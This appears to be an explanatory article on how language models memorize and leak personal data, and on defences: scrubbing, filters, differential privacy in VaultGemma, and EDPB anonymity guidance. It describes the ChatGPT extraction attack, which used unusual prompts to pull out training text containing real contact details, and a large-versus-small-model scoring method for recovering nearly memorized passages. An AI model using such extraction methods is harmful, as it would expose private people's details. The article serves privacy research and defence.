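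A filter that blocks private details needs a list of them, and nobody has a list that covers everyone. Building one would mean collecting everyone's details in one place. A Bloom filter doesn't store the entries themselves, but there are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so anyone who obtained the filter could test every one against it. The list also wouldn't settle which uses are harmful, since a doctor may be happy for patients to have her office address but not her home address.

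### Personal details recovered from ChatGPT

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported that unusual prompts could make ChatGPT stop responding as a chatbot and produce raw text. The prompts recovered more than 10,000 different passages of ChatGPT's training data for about $200 in fees. The longest passage was over 4,000 characters.

The researchers confirmed the copies by searching nine terabytes of web text, but this search missed many. When they checked 494 outputs by hand with Google, they found copied text in 150, while the automatic search had found it in 70.

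They also examined 15,000 outputs for personal details, such as phone numbers, addresses, social media accounts, and names with birthdays. In 16.9% of the outputs, or about 2,500, they found a detail that also appeared in the nine terabytes of web text, although some of these outputs may have repeated the same person's details. One contained somebody's e-mail signature with their contact information. Among the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8% had real ones. In the rest, ChatGPT had either invented the details or copied them from pages outside that web text.

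The 16.9% figure comes from an attack on ChatGPT, not from ordinary use. When the researchers gave it snippets of web text to continue, 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to a copied 50-token passage. The attack prompts raised that rate about 150-fold.

The researchers discovered the flaw on July 11, told OpenAI on August 30, and waited 90 days before publishing. They thanked the company for working with them to mitigate the flaw.

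### Addresses planted in training data

Outsiders can't tell how often the details that ChatGPT revealed appeared in its training data. Researchers can control how often details appear by planting them in a model's training data. The Enron emails that Hayes and colleagues used are a convenient source of such details, because the addresses in them are real but already public.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted Enron e-mail addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once. They checked that existing models, mainly the largest GPT-2, hadn't already memorized the addresses, then trained the models further on this text. They gave each model 25,000 ten-token prompts of random web text and counted the planted addresses in the output. This test doesn't require knowing the words that came before an address.

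In one experiment, researchers imitated a company whose users gradually agree to share their data. They trained ten models, the first on a tenth of a set of addresses and the last on the whole set. The model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. Adding addresses also put the earlier ones at greater risk. The last model revealed over seven times as many addresses from the original tenth as the first model did.

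The model reproduced some addresses only later in training, after it had trained on other people's addresses. Shared names explain most of these cases. If a model has trained on one John's address, later text about other Johns can make the first address easier to extract. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such delayed cases. When they deleted the later text that overlapped with the names in those addresses and repeated that part of the training, the model reproduced only 10 of the 177.

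Removing some addresses from the training data led the model to reveal others. The researchers deleted every address the model had revealed and trained it again from the same starting point. The deleted addresses stopped appearing, but the same prompts now produced addresses that the earlier model had not revealed. The researchers repeated the process, and it took four rounds before no new addresses appeared. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Retraining on identical data can change a model's output slightly, so they trained five more models without deleting anything. The deletions exposed more new addresses than this retraining did.

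The original model had already given the newly exposed addresses a high probability. A plausible explanation is that greedy decoding outputs only the most likely address after a given prompt, so deleting that address lets the next most likely one take its place. If so, a different prompt or random sampling might have revealed the second person's address even before the deletion. Borkar and colleagues therefore warn that other prompts could still extract addresses after the fourth round.

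These conditions favoured memorization, because the models saw the addresses in a small dataset at the end of their training. The dilution results from Hubble suggest that a model is much less likely to memorize an address that appears once among trillions of tokens. But companies often train finished models further on customers' records, which is much closer to this experiment.

### Details that the usual tests miss

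More and colleagues used a program to find 2,000 personal details in the Pile, cut each text off just before the detail, and checked whether a Pythia model produced it within the next 100 tokens. The best single model produced 22.16% of the details. Combining models of different sizes raised this to 30.97%, and combining versions saved at different points in training raised it to 33.07%.

Google's tests of its own models look much more reassuring. The first Gemma models reproduced some text that Google classed as potentially personal, though often at a much lower rate than other text. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Google says it observed no personal information in the text that Gemma 3 memorized.

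More and colleagues started with personal details and checked how many the model reproduced, whereas Google started with passages from across the training data and checked whether the reproduced ones contained personal details. A model could complete a phone number and still pass Google's test if it got enough of the surrounding 50 tokens wrong. The 22% may overstate memorization, since a model can sometimes guess a name from the text before it.

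Exact-match tests also miss data that a model reproduces almost correctly. If a model gets one digit of a person's nine-digit ID number wrong, the test doesn't count the number as reproduced, but somebody who suspects a single wrong digit has only 81 other numbers to try.

Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, measured how common such near misses are. For each of 7,000 passages from the Pile, they checked whether Pythia 6.9B ranked the correct token first at each of the last ten positions, given the correct text up to that point. The model got all ten right in 10.5% of the passages, which are the ones an exact test would find. It missed one or two tokens in about 19%.

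They call the remaining 89.5% "partially memorized" and conclude that the usual tests overlook most memorization. That label is too broad, because it applies to any passage with at least one wrong token, even if the model got all ten wrong. A model can also rank many of the right tokens first in a sentence it never saw in training, because those tokens are predictable.

Their extraction method is better evidence. It compares the model with a much smaller one, which should have memorized less, and favours tokens that the large model finds unusually likely. If p is the large model's probability for a token and r is the small model's, the score is

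2p / (1.5r + 0.5).

Suppose a large model and a small model both give "the" a probability of 0.5, while the large one gives "7" a probability of 0.4 and the small one gives it 0.01. Greedy decoding picks "the". This method scores "the" at 0.8 and "7" at about 1.55, so it picks "7". It recovered some passages in which greedy decoding got one or two tokens wrong.

The method requires a service that reveals the probabilities of its most likely tokens, and Chen and Shokri tested it on passages without private details. It probably works on some ID numbers too, since a model can't easily predict a number it hasn't seen, but the experiment doesn't show how often.

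### Scrubbing, refusals and pattern filters

A developer can remove personal details from the data before training. A program can recognize most phone numbers and e-mail addresses by their format, but people often write them in unusual ways, such as spelling out the "at" in an e-mail address. In the ChatGPT study, the researchers searched with format patterns and also with a language model, which helped them find such details. They didn't report how many the patterns had missed.

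Even an accurate scrubber misses a lot of personal data in a large collection. If the training data contained 100 million phone numbers and the scrubber caught 99% of them, a million would remain. Many private facts have no fixed format, so pattern matching won't catch, for example, a forum post describing a named neighbour's drinking. Borkar and colleagues point out that scrubbing can also remove information a model needs, particularly in health care.

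Deduplication is a weak defence here because a private detail may appear just once in the training data. Deduplicating the data for the Pythia models also only slightly reduced the total amount of text that the ChatGPT researchers could extract.

Chatbot training hides much of what a model has memorized. The researchers prompted ChatGPT with the 1,000 longest passages it had revealed, leaving the last 50 tokens off each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while a related model with less chatbot training completed 75%. An ordinary user was therefore unlikely to get these passages, but a tester who used only ordinary prompts would have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT had memorized very little.

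An output filter can search for the same patterns as a scrubber, and will miss the same unusual spellings. It also can't distinguish a private number from a restaurant's or an invented one. If it hides every phone number, it will protect people but also withhold the number of the nearest hospital. An operator could exempt known businesses and emergency lines, and a list of those would be much easier to compile than a list of everyone's private numbers.

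A prompt filter can block a request for a named person's home address, but it would do little to stop the ChatGPT extraction, because those prompts didn't mention anyone.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the influence of every training example, whatever it contains, so nobody has to identify the private details first.

Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in only one example. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

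Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S could be the set of all models that complete a particular person's phone number. The inequality then means that the probability of getting such a model when the example is included is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a small allowance δ. The smaller ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) are, the stronger the protection. If both were zero, the model could learn nothing from the example.

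*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion weights that had this protection throughout its training. Ordinary training calculates a change to the weights from each example in a batch and combines these changes. For this model, training also limited the size of each change and then added random noise. Batches averaged about 518,000 sequences, so a pattern found in thousands of them could still stand out from the noise, but a phone number in one sequence could not.

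The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, including a sequence in training can raise the probability of any result to at most about 7.4 times what it would otherwise be, plus δ. Suppose a random ten-digit phone number appears in only one sequence. A model trained without that sequence has a one in 10 billion chance of guessing the number in a single attempt. With the sequence included, the chance is at most about one in 1.2 billion.

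The guarantee is much weaker for repeated text, because it treats every copy as a separate example. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, though usually fewer than three. Under the general rule, seven copies of a sequence multiply ε by seven, which raises the factor from 7.4 to about 1.2 million. The limit for the phone number is then roughly one in 7,000. The real chance could be far lower, but the guarantee now offers little protection. The person's number may also appear on other pages.

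Google tested VaultGemma for memorization the same way it tested Gemma 3, using about a million training passages, and found no verbatim or near-verbatim copies. Every earlier Gemma model had reproduced a detectable amount of its training text. If the passages were a random sample, finding no copies in a million is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.0003%. The test would miss a correct phone number in an otherwise inaccurate continuation, so the mathematical guarantee is more informative for short details.

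This protection made the model noticeably worse. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is partly due to Gemma 3's newer design and training method, not only to VaultGemma's privacy protection. But one would expect that protection to cause a large loss on trivia, because limiting each example's influence should make it harder for a model to learn facts that appear in only a few examples.

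A company can instead start with an existing model and apply differential privacy only to the further training. This protects the customers whose records the company adds, but not the people whose details the model had already memorized.

### When a model counts as anonymous

European data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous data, so a company can run a model that counts as anonymous without the duties that come with handling personal data. In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous.

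The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out a test with two conditions. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that a user could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

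Both conditions apply to every person in the training data, so a low average rate of copying is not enough. A model that reveals one phone number in a million could still fail because of that one person. Regulators decide case by case, and may expect stronger evidence for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's employees can use.

The EDPB notes that safeguards on the output may make it harder to get personal data by querying a model, but may not stop somebody who has direct access to it. It also warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. ChatGPT, for example, seemed to reveal very little until researchers found a new kind of prompt.

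Differential privacy is one of the measures the EDPB tells regulators to look for when judging whether a model is anonymous, though no single measure is decisive. VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, would have a much stronger case than an ordinary model. But the EDPB's test concerns people, and VaultGemma's guarantee applies to single training sequences, so it may not protect someone whose details appear in many of them.

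A company that trained a model unlawfully has a strong reason to make the model anonymous. If the company can show that running the model involves no personal data, the EDPB's view is that the earlier violation should not affect the model's later use.

On July 7, 2026, the board adopted two further sets of guidelines for public consultation. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply to data in general. Under the three criteria they propose, nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other information about that person, or infer something meaningful about them from it. Data that fails one of these criteria may still be anonymous, but needs further analysis. Once final, the guidelines will replace a 2014 opinion that the 2024 test for AI models relies on, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

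Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another, depending on what each could realistically do with it. If regulators apply this to models, a customer who can only chat with a model might be in a different position from someone who has its weights.

The draft also suggests a test for inferences that closely resembles differential privacy. A company can compare what someone could infer from the data with and without one person's records. If the inference works equally well without them, it comes from general patterns and doesn't count against anonymity. For example, a bank can learn from past loans which kinds of applicants tend to default, and apply this to a new customer without revealing anything about a past one. A model that completes a phone number only when the owner's web page was in its training data would fail the test.

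The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover the collection of training data. They recommend excluding websites that typically contain certain kinds of personal data, filtering by format after collection, and replacing real details with synthetic ones where feasible. They also treat measures against memorization and regurgitation as relevant when regulators weigh a company's interests against people's rights. For especially sensitive data, the board expects controls at every stage, which can include stronger output filters and prompt restrictions, according to the privacy association IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*. Consultation on the draft ran until October 30, 2026.
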